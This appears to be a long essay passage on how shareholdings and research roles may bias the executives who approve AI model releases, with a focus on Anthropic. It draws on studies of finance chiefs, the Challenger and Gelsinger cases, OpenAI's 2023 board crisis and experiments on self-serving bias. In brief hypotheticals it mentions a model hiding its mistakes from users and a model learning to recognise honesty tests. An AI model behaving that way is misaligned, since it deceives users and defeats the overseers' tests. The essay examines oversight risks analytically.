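The example leaves out the benefits of a useful model to people who own no shares. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Customers received most of the rest. If the same percentage applied here, a release that added $20 billion to the company's value would be worth about $900 billion to society, and the break-even risk for society would rise to about 3%. The executive's break-even risk is 1.8%, so a purely selfish executive would then be slightly too cautious.

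That seems generous for a single release by a frontier developer. Customers who can't have the new model can often use a competitor's or the company's previous one, and refusing to release it may delay the benefits by only a few months. Some of the $20 billion may also come from taking customers from other developers, which makes shareholders richer without creating much for anyone else. Still, a shareholder receives only a small part of the benefits and bears only a small part of the harm. A shareholding makes its owner too timid if it leaves out more of the benefits, and too bold if it leaves out more of the harm, as it does when a model has a real chance of causing a disaster much larger than the company.

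#### A billionaire's next $360 million

Someone with a $20 billion stake can already buy almost anything, so another $360 million should matter little. It is a gain of 1.8%, like $1,800 to a person with $100,000.

Economists often assume that the same percentage change in wealth matters equally to the rich and the poor, which amounts to measuring satisfaction by the logarithm of wealth. For an executive with $20 billion in shares and $280 million in cash from earlier sales, ignoring tax, release raises the logarithm of wealth by 0.0176, while the company's collapse lowers it by 4.28. By this measure, release is worth the risk to the executive only if the chance of collapse is below about 0.4%, compared with 1.8% when counting only dollars.

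So a rich executive has good selfish reasons to be more careful than the simple example implies. But the executive's limit of 0.4% is still about six times society's limit of 0.07%, and at the example's 0.1% risk the executive still comes out ahead. Some very rich people also value money differently, as a measure of success or a way to fund other projects. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported that during the OpenAI trial, Musk's lawyer questioned Brockman about a journal entry from 2017: “Financially, what will take me to $1B?” Brockman wrote that before he had the fortune, and an opponent chose the line, so it is poor evidence about how a person with $30 billion makes decisions.

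By the same reasoning, a hired executive paid in shares could be more tempted than the founder they replace. If extra money matters less to people who already have plenty, a 10% change in the share price may matter more to a newcomer with $3 million in stock and a mortgage than to the founder.

#### Sharing the danger

Executives also live in the world their models affect. A large shareholding gives them little reason to risk a catastrophe that would kill everyone, including them. Few people with $20 billion would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of death to have $20.36 billion. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Anyone who believes that has a strong selfish reason not to increase that chance.

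This protection is much weaker for smaller disasters. US government agencies typically value preventing one death at a little over $10 million, so $30 trillion of harm could represent nearly 3 million deaths. A disaster of that size would be one of the worst in history and could far exceed anything the company could pay for, but any particular person would have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of dying in it. Multiplying that by the 0.1% chance that the disaster happens puts the executive's own risk of death at around 1 in 3 million, about the same as from driving 30 miles in the United States.

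Even when the risk is extinction, the executive may think a competitor will soon release something equally dangerous. Refusing would then do little to improve their own chance of survival, and they would still lose the money.

#### Accidents that hurt the company

Shareholders have good reason to prevent accidents that the public would quickly trace to their company. Suppose the release carried a 5% chance of a security failure that drove away customers and cut the share price by 40%. That failure would reduce the executive's stake by $8 billion, so the expected loss is $400 million, more than the $360 million gain. A selfish executive would refuse to release and would have some reason to pay for better tests.

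Owning shares gives much less reason to worry about harm that appears years later, that nobody can trace to one developer, or that is so large that the company would fail long before paying for the damage. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the company wrote at length about risks to investors and little about risks to everyone else. That is to be expected in a prospectus, which exists to inform investors. Anyone who thought about risk only as a shareholder would focus on much the same risks.

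Refusing a release may also cost less than $20 billion. Two days after Anthropic announced its November pause in releases, Moadel (2026) asked in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* whether the shares would ever return to $100. Other news could explain the rise, and investors may have expected the pause to be short, so the rise doesn't show that they welcomed it. But it weakens the argument that holding a model back must make its owners poorer.

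A long delay would probably be more expensive. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models, and that the models' capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. If a competitor took the lead while Anthropic waited, the founders could lose far more than the profit from one model.

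### The promise to give away 80%

All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give 80% of their shares to philanthropic causes. Canelakes cites an estimate that the combined pledge is worth $112 billion at the $83 offering price. Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and they are not legally binding. According to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), the founders could give through charities, private foundations or donor-advised funds and still keep their joint voting control of the company.

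A founder who keeps the promise would have about $4 billion of a $19.9 billion stake left for personal use. In the hypothetical release, the executive's personal gain drops from $360 million to $72 million, and the other $288 million goes to causes the executive has chosen. This greatly reduces the personal temptation. The promise also makes greed a less convincing explanation of anything the founders do, since someone who mainly wanted to be rich would be unlikely to plan to give away four-fifths of a fortune.

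The pledge does not remove the conflict, because a donor also wants the share price to be high. It may even undo some of the protection that comes from being rich, since billionaires run out of things to buy much sooner than they run out of people to help. The charity evaluator GiveWell has estimated that its top charities can save a life for roughly $5,000. At that rate, $288 million would save more than 50,000 lives, although the cost per life would rise as the cheapest opportunities filled up. A conscientious executive with little interest in more personal wealth could still be strongly motivated by the chance to save that many people.

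A donor who did the whole calculation would still refuse the hypothetical release, because an expected loss of $30 billion to other people is about a hundred times the donation. But the donation is a definite sum, while the 0.1% risk is a guess, and if the executive guessed 100 times too low, the expected loss would seem about equal to the donation. Working for a good cause does not make that mistake less likely, and experiments on biased judgment suggest it may make the mistake easier to justify.

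The same applies to the company. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, 5% of its total, into a Public Benefit Fund. Its board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by 50% above a baseline. Canelakes cites a report that the baseline is the $83 offering price, which would put the first trigger at about $124.50. On December 3 the shares were about 4% below that. Reaching the trigger would let the board give away shares worth roughly $40 billion. The founders would receive none of it, but someone who cared about the causes it would fund would have a good, public-spirited reason to hope that the next model did well.

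A founder could reduce this pull by donating shares to an independent charity that sold them promptly. The gift's value would then no longer depend on how the company did. The timing, amounts and recipients are still undecided, so most of the money the founders have promised to charity will rise and fall with Anthropic's share price for at least some months.

### Other executives paid in shares

There are too few AI safety executives for a large study comparing those who own shares with those who don't. But researchers have studied finance chiefs, company lawyers and bank chiefs, who also have to limit what a company does while sharing in its profits.

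Finance chiefs are the closest match to AI safety executives. They are responsible for honest accounts, which involve many estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay their bills. Jiang, Petroni and Wang (2010), in *CFOs and CEOs*, looked at large US companies between 1993 and 2006. They measured how far reported profits rested on such estimates instead of cash, and how often companies met or beat the profits that stock analysts had forecast. Both are signs of earnings management, the use of judgment calls to make profits look better. Both were more strongly linked to the finance chief's share incentives than to the chief executive's, which suggests that shareholdings affect a judgment most when they belong to the person making it.

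The founders score unusually high on the study's measure of incentives, which is the amount an executive gains from a 1% rise in the share price, divided by that amount plus salary and bonus. A finance chief with $5 million in shares and options and $500,000 in yearly pay scores about 0.09. Gerut puts Dario Amodei's salary at $1.4 million, which gives him a score of about 0.99 at the offering price, close to the maximum of 1. Very few finance chiefs can have scored near that, so the study can't show whether the effect keeps growing at such levels or fades once an executive is rich enough. The link is also a correlation, which could arise because fast-growing companies both pay in shares and have accounts that are harder to estimate.

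In *Why do CFOs become involved in material accounting manipulations?*, Feng, Ge, Luo and colleagues (2011) studied more serious misconduct. They compared companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had accused of manipulating their accounts with similar companies that it had not accused. The finance chiefs in the two groups had similar share incentives, but the chief executives of the accused companies had larger incentives and more power than their counterparts. The finance chiefs also faced heavy legal penalties for taking part. Feng and colleagues concluded that most finance chiefs who took part had given in to pressure from the chief executive and were not after a quick profit.

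Taking away the safety executive's shares might not solve the problem. An executive with no stake could still approve a dangerous model because the chief executive wanted it released and could end their career. A founder with $20 billion does not need the job and is better placed to resist. At Anthropic, though, Amodei, the chief executive, and Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer, have nearly identical stakes. If Amodei's shares have pushed him toward release, Kaplan has the same financial reason to agree, even though he is wealthy enough to refuse.

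The two studies are consistent if owning shares makes people more lenient on close calls without making them willing to commit fraud. *Corporate General Counsel and Financial Reporting Quality* (Hopkins, Maydew and Venkatachalam, 2015) reports a similar pattern among general counsel, the senior lawyers whose job includes keeping a company within the law. Companies with highly paid general counsel had more aggressive accounting and lower-quality reports, but those lawyers seemed to keep their companies from breaking the accounting rules outright. The study is about the lawyers' pay, so it is weaker evidence about shares in particular.

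If safety executives behave like those lawyers, the danger is greatest where rules are loose. A well-paid lawyer can do a lot to help colleagues and still stop at a fixed legal limit. Anthropic's current policy sets few fixed limits for its two approvers, so most of their decisions are the kind of close call where these studies found that financial incentives matter. The studies give less reason to expect a safety executive to hide a failed test.

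*Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) found that companies that gave their chief executives more of their pay in stock options later had more product recalls. The effect was weaker when the chief executive was a founder or had been in the post for a long time. These findings support Anthropic's arrangement, because its approvers are founders and options make up less than 1% of their holdings. But recalls are visible accidents that shareholders already have reason to avoid, so the findings may not apply to harms that never affect the share price.

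The 2008 financial crisis provides evidence on whether executives are more careful when they have a great deal to lose. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) compared chief executives' incentives at nearly 100 large US banks in 2006 with the banks' performance from July 2007 to December 2008. On average, the chief executives held shares and options worth more than eight times their yearly pay. Banks whose chief executives had incentives more closely aligned with those of shareholders did no better in the crisis, and there was some evidence that they did worse.

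The chief executives had not seen the crisis coming either. They did not sell their shares beforehand, and they lost at least $30 million each on average, with a median loss of a little over $5 million. They seem to have believed in what their banks were doing rather than knowingly gambled with other people's money, and a large personal stake did not help them notice the danger. An AI executive who sincerely thinks a model is safe could make the same mistake with $20 billion at risk.

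*The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) disputed the idea that the collapse of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had ruined the bankers who ran them. Between 2000 and 2008, the top five executives at each bank took out a combined total of about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman Brothers in cash bonuses and share sales. They lost a great deal when their banks collapsed, but they had already made themselves rich. The founders of Anthropic have sold a far smaller part of their holdings, about 1.4% each, but if the company failed tomorrow, each would still have the proceeds of a $280 million sale.

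## What leading research does to the decision

If Anthropic's founders gave away all their shares, Jared Kaplan would no longer gain money by approving a model, but he would still be judging the results of a line of research he helped to start. Accountants often have to judge figures that they or their colleagues produced, and they have dealt with this similar problem for much longer than AI companies have.

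### Five threats to independence

The code of ethics of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) lists five kinds of threat to an accountant's objectivity: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. The code does not bind AI companies, but all five threats can apply to a research head who approves models, and money is only one source of them.

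A self-interest threat is the risk that a financial or other interest will improperly influence someone's judgment. A research head without shares may still want to be known for building the world's best model. A successful release also helps them recruit good researchers and win funding for their next project.

Self-review is the threat that someone will not properly evaluate earlier work, their own or a colleague's, that they now have to rely on. IESBA's example is an accountant who does the feasibility study for buying a company and later decides how to account for the purchase. An AI research head might choose a training method meant to make a model honest, and then have to interpret the model's good results on honesty tests. The model may be honest, or it may only have learned to recognize tests. The second possibility would mean that the research head's method had failed, perhaps in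 earlier models too, which gives them a reason unrelated to the evidence to believe the model is honest.

Because the definition includes colleagues' work, everyone who reviews their own company's model faces some threat of self-review. The threat is greatest for whoever directed the work.

An advocacy threat arises when someone promotes their employer's position so strongly that they lose their objectivity. IESBA accepts that accountants may promote their employer's position as long as what they say is true. But a research head may spend a year telling the board, investors and new recruits that a project deserves a billion dollars' worth of computing power. It is then hard for them to judge the project's results as if someone else had proposed it.

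Long familiarity with colleagues makes people too sympathetic to them or too ready to accept their work. A research head probably hired many of the people who trained the model and has often seen them be right. Trusting them is usually sensible, which makes it hard to notice when it isn't.

Intimidation is the threat that real or perceived pressure will stop someone from acting objectively. A co-founder has less to fear from a boss than most employees do, but pressure can also come from subordinates. Top researchers can easily find jobs with competitors, and they may leave if the company keeps holding back their work. The research head can also unintentionally intimidate the people who test the model if those people depend on the research head for promotion.

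Facing one of these threats is not misconduct in itself, but the accountant must ask whether a reasonable and informed outsider would find the threat acceptable. If not, they must remove its cause, reduce it with safeguards or give up the task. Outside auditors, who must be independent of the company whose accounts they check, face stricter rules than accountants who work there. A finance chief can own shares and help run the business partly because an independent auditor examines the accounts afterwards. A research head with the final say on safety does something like both jobs, since they help produce the evidence about a model and then decide whether it is good enough.

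### Decisions before the sign-off

A research head can influence a safety sign-off months before anyone asks for their approval, through decisions about training schedules and how to divide computing power. These decisions could weaken a safety review, but AI companies publish little about how they make them, so outsiders can't tell how often that happens.

Suppose a research head plans to finish training on March 1 and launch on April 1. On March 25 a tester discovers that the model sometimes hides its mistakes from users, and estimates that finding out why will take six weeks. Ten weeks of testing would have left time for this, but the schedule allows only a month, so to investigate, the research head would have to postpone the launch and explain the delay to everyone who was counting on the date.

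Safety and capabilities researchers also compete for the same computer chips, and fewer chips for testing can mean fewer chances to find a problem. If a model does something dangerous in a fraction *p* of attempts at a task, the chance that *n* independent attempts all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 attempts, a team that runs 500 attempts has a 61% chance of never seeing it. With 5,000 attempts, that chance falls below 1%. An executive who gave the team only enough computing power for 500 attempts could truthfully report that the tests found nothing.

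The choice of tests matters as much as the number. A model may look unable to help with a biological weapon if testers don't give it the software tools and extra training that a determined attacker would use. Research heads know better than almost anyone how to bring out a model's full abilities, so they can design an unusually demanding test or predict which one the model is likely to pass.

Leading research also leaves an executive less time to review safety. The weeks before a launch are likely to be the busiest in both jobs, so the executive has to read a long risk assessment while the research team is asking for decisions about the same model.

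A research head who cares about safety can use these powers to improve it. They can add a month of testing or move chips to the safety team on their own authority, while a separate safety officer would have to ask.

The research head may also supervise the people who write the risk assessment. NASA had a similar problem before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the shuttle's booster rockets, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw hardware development. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA had placed safety offices under the organizations they were supposed to check.

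Those offices missed a clear warning. More than half of the flights from the tenth shuttle mission to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, had leaks or erosion at the seals in the booster rockets' main joints, but nobody analyzed the trend. The commission thought that an effective safety organization might have prevented the accident, but it also blamed staff cuts. The chief engineer, who had overall responsibility for safety, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. We therefore can't tell how much of the failure came from the reporting lines. NASA later created a safety office that reported directly to the head of the agency.

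### Robert Lund and the Challenger launch

Robert Lund was vice president of engineering at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets. Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each rocket, and Thiokol's engineers feared that cold would make them too stiff to seal in time. On January 27, the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. That evening Lund told NASA that Thiokol recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight.

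Officials at Marshall objected. One of them, George Hardy, said the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol's staff then left the call to talk privately. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they could see that nobody was listening. Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund, Mason and two other managers decided to recommend the launch.

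Lund attributed his change of mind to confusion over what Thiokol had to prove. Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its rockets were ready to fly. That evening, he testified, "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol could not. Some O-rings were damaged on earlier flights without causing an accident, so nobody could be certain that these would fail.

A safety executive could make the same mistake without noticing. When the evidence is incomplete, the executive will hold a model back if they require proof that it is safe, but release it if they require proof that it is dangerous. A research head who has worked on the model for a year and expects it to be fine may slip into requiring proof of danger. Anthropic's 2025 policy guarded against this by putting the burden of proof on the company, but the 2026 policy leaves more to the judgment of the two executives who approve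 models.

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". It did not find that Lund stood to gain personally or that his two roles changed his mind. Lund and Mason remembered a calm discussion that ended in a judgment call, and Mason said NASA's comments made little difference to his thinking. Pressure from a customer and a more senior manager could explain Lund's reversal at least as well as his management duties. A co-founder would face less pressure from superiors.

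Lund was in charge of engineering at the company that made the rockets, but he opposed the launch at first and warned an important customer of the danger. His first recommendation is evidence that people can judge their own organization's work honestly. He understood the engineers' concerns when he changed his mind, so more technical knowledge might not have helped him.

### James Wilson and the death of Jesse Gelsinger

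Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, had a partial form of a rare liver disorder that diet and drugs mostly kept under control. In 1999 he joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania, where researchers were looking for a safe dose of a new gene therapy that used a modified virus to carry a working gene into the liver. The researchers did not expect the treatment to benefit him. He received the therapy that September and died four days later.

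James Wilson directed the institute that ran the trial. He was also the trial's sponsor, which made him responsible for it to regulators. Steinbrook writes in *The Gelsinger Case* that Wilson worked on the virus, the animal studies, the design of the trial and the analysis of its results. The university said he did not recruit or treat patients. Wilson had also helped found Genovo, which had the rights to market his discoveries and gave the institute over $4 million a year. He and his immediate family owned 30% of the company.

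In 1995, the university's conflict-of-interest committee had already asked how James Wilson could avoid being influenced by his stake when he made decisions that might affect Genovo. It let him keep the shares but recommended removing their voting rights and barring him from the company's scientific advisory board. University documents from the time implicitly valued the stake at $28.5 million to $33 million, according to the legal scholar Robin Fretwell Wilson (2010) in *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger*. These measures reduced James Wilson's control over the company but left him in control of the research.

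Serious problems came to light after Gelsinger's death. On the day of treatment, his liver was not working well enough for him to qualify for the trial. Some earlier patients had shown signs of liver damage severe enough that the researchers should have put the study on hold. The researchers had also been slow to tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about monkeys that developed liver failure after receiving the virus at about 15 times Gelsinger's dose. The FDA cited Wilson for six violations of its rules.

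Stopping the trial would have been painful for any research leader, whether or not they held shares, because it would have meant delaying a project that had taken years and admitting that a virus designed to be safer than earlier versions might not be safe enough.

No official body found that Wilson's shares caused the violations. The six violations the FDA cited concerned how he ran the trial, reported on it and obtained patients' consent. The Justice Department accused the researchers and their institutions of four kinds of false statement or claim, none of them about the shares (see its announcement, *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen’s Death*, in the University of Pennsylvania Almanac, 2005). They settled without admitting the allegations, and Wilson has said that the prospect of financial gain played no role in any clinical decision. Gelsinger's family did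 raise the financial interests in a lawsuit, but that case also settled. A trial would have had to consider when an undisclosed conflict makes someone legally liable, as *Legal liabilities in research* explains.

Fretwell Wilson grants that a conflict does not prove that a researcher's judgment was affected, and thinks such proof will probably never exist unless the researcher confesses. An outside panel appointed by the university still advised that it may be unwise for investigators to hold shares connected with clinical trials, "even if, in reality, there is no practical effect whatsoever".

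The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Looking back, years after Penn gene-therapy death* (2009) reports that James Wilson had "tremendous regrets" and was concentrating on basic laboratory and animal studies that he said should have come a decade earlier. Self-review could lead a scientist to move to human trials too soon, but so could ordinary optimism. Wilson had both a financial conflict and a role conflict, so the case can't show how much selling his shares would have helped.

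### Ilya Sutskever's three jobs at OpenAI

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and a member of its board. In July he and Jan Leike became co-leaders of a new team researching how to control AI systems much smarter than humans. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing power. Sutskever was therefore responsible for making the models more capable and for finding out how to make them safe. As a director, he also supervised Sam Altman, the chief executive, to whom he reported as chief scientist.

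Sutskever's seat on the board gave him a decisive vote. The board had six members, including Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. The three directors from outside the company needed a fourth vote to dismiss Altman, and Sutskever provided it on November 17.

Three days after the board dismissed Altman, Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the decision, had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite the company. By then most of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Sutskever signed their letter too. Altman returned within a week of his dismissal.

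Familiarity and intimidation could both explain the reversal. Sutskever had worked with many of these people for years, and they could have ruined the company by leaving. Selling his shares would not have removed that pressure. But he may have decided that OpenAI could not do useful safety research, or anything else, without its staff. That would have been reasonable for a chief scientist, an alignment researcher or a director to conclude.

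The dispute shows that a senior insider who can help dismiss the chief executive may still find it hard to oppose the staff. It was not about a model, but a research head who refused to release a popular model could face a similar revolt.

### Jared Kaplan's research and reporting lines

Kaplan, who was a theoretical physicist before he worked on AI, helped to publish scaling laws in 2020 that quantify how language models improve. When developers use computing power efficiently, a model's error in predicting text is roughly proportional to *C*^−0.05, where *C* is the amount of computing used in training. Ten times as much computing therefore reduces the error by about 11%. The pattern held across a huge range of sizes, so a company could estimate how much a bigger model would improve before paying to train it.

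At Anthropic he also helped develop constitutional AI, a safety method that trains a model to criticize and revise its own answers according to written principles.

How this record affects his judgment as Responsible Scaling Officer probably depends on the question. Test results suggesting that a model has become dangerously capable fit well with the scaling laws, so he has little professional reason to doubt them. He would find it harder to accept that Anthropic's training had failed to make a model honest or controllable, because he helped invent some of the methods. Self-review is therefore a greater concern when he judges a model's behavior and safeguards than when he judges its abilities. There is no public evidence that self-review has led him to a wrong decision.

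Kaplan has also supervised someone who was writing the rules Kaplan applies. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband to work on the company's AI* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025), published in Fortune in February 2025, reported that Holden Karnofsky had joined Anthropic in January, was working on the Responsible Scaling Policy and reported to Kaplan. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president, which makes him the brother-in-law of Dario Amodei, who approves models together with Kaplan. Karnofsky and Dario Amodei were also once roommates.

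Anthropic confirmed that Karnofsky was working on the policy and on safety planning for highly advanced AI, and that he reported to Kaplan. It gave his title as "a member of the technical staff". In the answers Fortune published, Anthropic did not say whether it saw a conflict of interest in this arrangement.

Karnofsky was helping to write the rules for decisions made by his brother-in-law and his manager. His position was very similar to one of IESBA's examples of a familiarity threat, in which an accountant is responsible for a company's financial reporting while a close relative who works there makes decisions that affect it. Anthropic's rule against close personal relationships covers its outside reviewers but not the people who write the policy.

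There are good reasons to give Karnofsky the job anyway. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, and served on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. It's normal for the person in charge of a policy to manage the people who draft it, and the board has to approve any changes. His family ties may have made it easier for him to disagree with Kaplan, since he had less reason than most employees to fear for his career. But those ties do less to protect against assumptions that he, Kaplan and the Amodeis all share. The reporting line may have changed since early 2025, but Karnofsky led the 2026 rewrite of the policy.

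### How much safety and capabilities research overlap

A company could end the role conflict by keeping everyone who makes models more capable out of safety decisions. Kaplan's (2023) argument to US senators in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* counts against this separation. He said that some of the most serious dangers may appear only in very advanced models, so researchers need to work with those models to find convincing evidence of them. Some of this research also requires developing AI systems in-house, he added, so access to someone else's model is not enough. He acknowledged that safety research could also speed up dangerous technology, and called the choice a balancing act.

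It can be hard to say whether a project is safety research or capabilities research. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (2022), Kaplan and other Anthropic researchers used people's preferences between pairs of answers to train models to be more helpful and less harmful. In the larger models, this training also improved performance on almost all of the standard language tests they tried.

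A strict wall could leave safety staff with outdated knowledge. They might not hear that a team had changed the training data in the last month, or realize that the change made an important test unreliable. The Challenger accident also supports this concern. Four senior NASA officials who were far removed from the engineering, including the launch director and the head of the shuttle program, told the Rogers Commission that they had not known about Thiokol's objections. The launch director said that he would not have launched if he had known.

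This is a stronger argument for consulting researchers than for letting one of them make the final decision. Thiokol's engineers understood the risk well enough to explain it, and a phone call to the launch director might have saved the crew. An AI research head could explain a model's weaknesses to an independent person who then decides. That would work less well if the most valuable knowledge were hard to put into words, such as an experienced researcher's feeling that a set of results looks wrong. Nobody outside the companies knows how often a sign-off depends on such intuition.

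Because safety research and product work overlap, it is harder to check how a research head divides resources between them. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can count as safety research, but it also makes a better product. A company could honestly report that it uses a third of its computing power for safety, even if most of that third goes to work it would have done anyway to attract customers. The research head may also decide what counts as safety, and may sincerely believe in a definition that makes the company's safety effort look larger.

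## How interests bias sincere judgment

A research head who counts too much work as safety research may sincerely believe the count is right. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusion they want through what feels like an ordinary weighing of the evidence. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002), in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, argued that the real problem in auditing was unconscious bias rather than fraud, and that even the most honest and meticulous auditors could distort a company's figures without meaning to. If they are right, a company can't rely on its safety executives' honesty alone, because their stake in the outcome may already have shaped what they believe.

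### How a stake enters an honest judgment

The bias can start with which reasons come to mind. Suppose a model scores poorly on a test of whether it can help someone build a biological weapon. An executive who hopes to release the model will easily think of reasons to trust the result, such as the testers' skill or earlier models' poor scores. Someone who hoped to stop the release would sooner wonder whether the testers had tried hard enough. Both sets of reasons may be true, so checking the executive's reasons for accuracy won't reveal the bias, because the bias is in which reasons the executive overlooked.

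People also scrutinize evidence less when they welcome it, so they recheck alarming results but report reassuring ones without rechecking. Suppose a test is wrong 20% of the time, and a team repeats it only after an alarming result, then uses the second result. A dangerous model now passes 36% of the time instead of 20%, because in another 16% of cases it fails at first and then passes. A team that repeated only reassuring results would pass a dangerous model 4% of the time, but would hold back a safe one 36% of the time. Neither team has to misreport anything, and rechecking a surprising result is normally good science. Robert Lund's switch from wanting proof of safety to wanting proof of danger had a similar effect.

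Small increases in risk can add up over many approvals. A company approves further training, then internal use, then a release, and starts again with the next model. If each model is 10% riskier than the last, the twenty-first is nearly seven times as risky as the first. An executive who withholds approval has to explain why a 10% increase matters now when it didn't before.

Past approvals can change beliefs too. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) explain in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* that people who notice they have acted against their stated beliefs often revise the beliefs, since they can't change what they did. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) offered a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't know how far a conflict has compromised them. Laboratory experiments seldom last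 long enough to test such a gradual process, so there is less evidence for it than for people weighing information in their own favor.

### One lawsuit, two sides

The best-known experiment on this kind of bias used a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sought $100,000 from the driver who had hit him. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of students the same 27 pages of testimony and made one the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each student guessed what a judge who had read the same file had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000. The pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) reports that the defendant started with $10, every $10,000 in the case was worth $1, and delay cost both sides legal fees.

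Half the pairs learned their roles before they read the file. The plaintiffs in this group predicted an award about $18,500 higher than the defendants did, a large gap given that the judge had awarded $30,560, and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. The other half learned their roles only after reading the file and making their predictions. The gap in this group was about $7,000, which had to be chance because nobody knew their role yet, and only 6% of the pairs failed to settle.

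So the bias seems to come from knowing one's side while reading. Autor suggests that people find it easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. An earlier version of the experiment, with 160 students, supports this explanation. Plaintiffs predicted awards $14,527 higher than defendants did, and each side remembered more of the arguments in its own favor (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019, *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*). Unlike the students who learned their roles after reading, a research head knows which result they want months before the test results exist.

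Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Students who knew their roles first again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and the data favored no effect over the original finding. The researchers still called the replication a success, partly because students' bias toward their own side in weighing the legal arguments fully accounted for the drop in settlements. Their result is a good reason to distrust the size of the original effect. It casts less doubt on the gap in predictions, which matters more for a safety sign-off and which other researchers have found in larger groups.

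Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, randomly assigned 391 law students to argue one side of a real insider-trading case in a mock Supreme Court. Over 50% of the students who argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with under 20% of those who argued against it. Most had learned their role no more than about 40 minutes earlier. Some saw a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as a "neutral, sober observer", but it made no detectable difference.

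In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) reduced the bias by asking people to list the weaknesses in their own side's case. They gave the motorcycle case to 98 business students, and half received this instruction before predicting the award. The gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' predictions was $4,676 with the instruction and $21,783 without it. Telling people about the bias had not helped in the researchers' earlier work, because they expected their opponent to be biased but thought themselves immune.

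Stark and Milyavsky tried nearly the same exercise on 468 law students acting as lawyers in the case. Listing weaknesses reduced the bias in their predictions of the award but not in their views of what settlement would be fair. A safety sign-off requires both kinds of judgment. If executives are like these students, making them write down the case against release could improve their estimate of the risk but still leave them too willing to accept it.

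### Paid to be accurate

The students may have been only playing their parts. Moore and colleagues tested this by paying people to be impartial. They put 112 people into groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an agent for each. The agents advised their clients and then privately gave the experimenter their most impartial estimate of the company's value. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and agents whose estimates came within $3 million of that earned an extra $3.

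The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. They seem to have believed what they told their clients. They also knew their role had affected them, but not by how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. In a follow-up experiment with another 112 people, 57% of the agents bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts', and only 25% were right.

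Some agents earned a fixed $9, some a payment that rose with their client's profit, and some whatever extra the client chose to give them. The type of pay did not significantly affect their private estimates. Agents on the fixed fee favored their client even though they gained nothing by it. This is evidence that taking away an executive's shares would leave some of the bias. It is weaker evidence that money doesn't matter, because there were only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay, and they were competing for a few dollars. Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "self-serving bias" because the bias persists after people have given up the role, when they no longer have any motive to distort their views.

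Moore and colleagues also tested 139 auditors from one of the four biggest US accounting firms. Nine later withdrew their answers. Each auditor judged five cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. More experienced auditors were no less affected.

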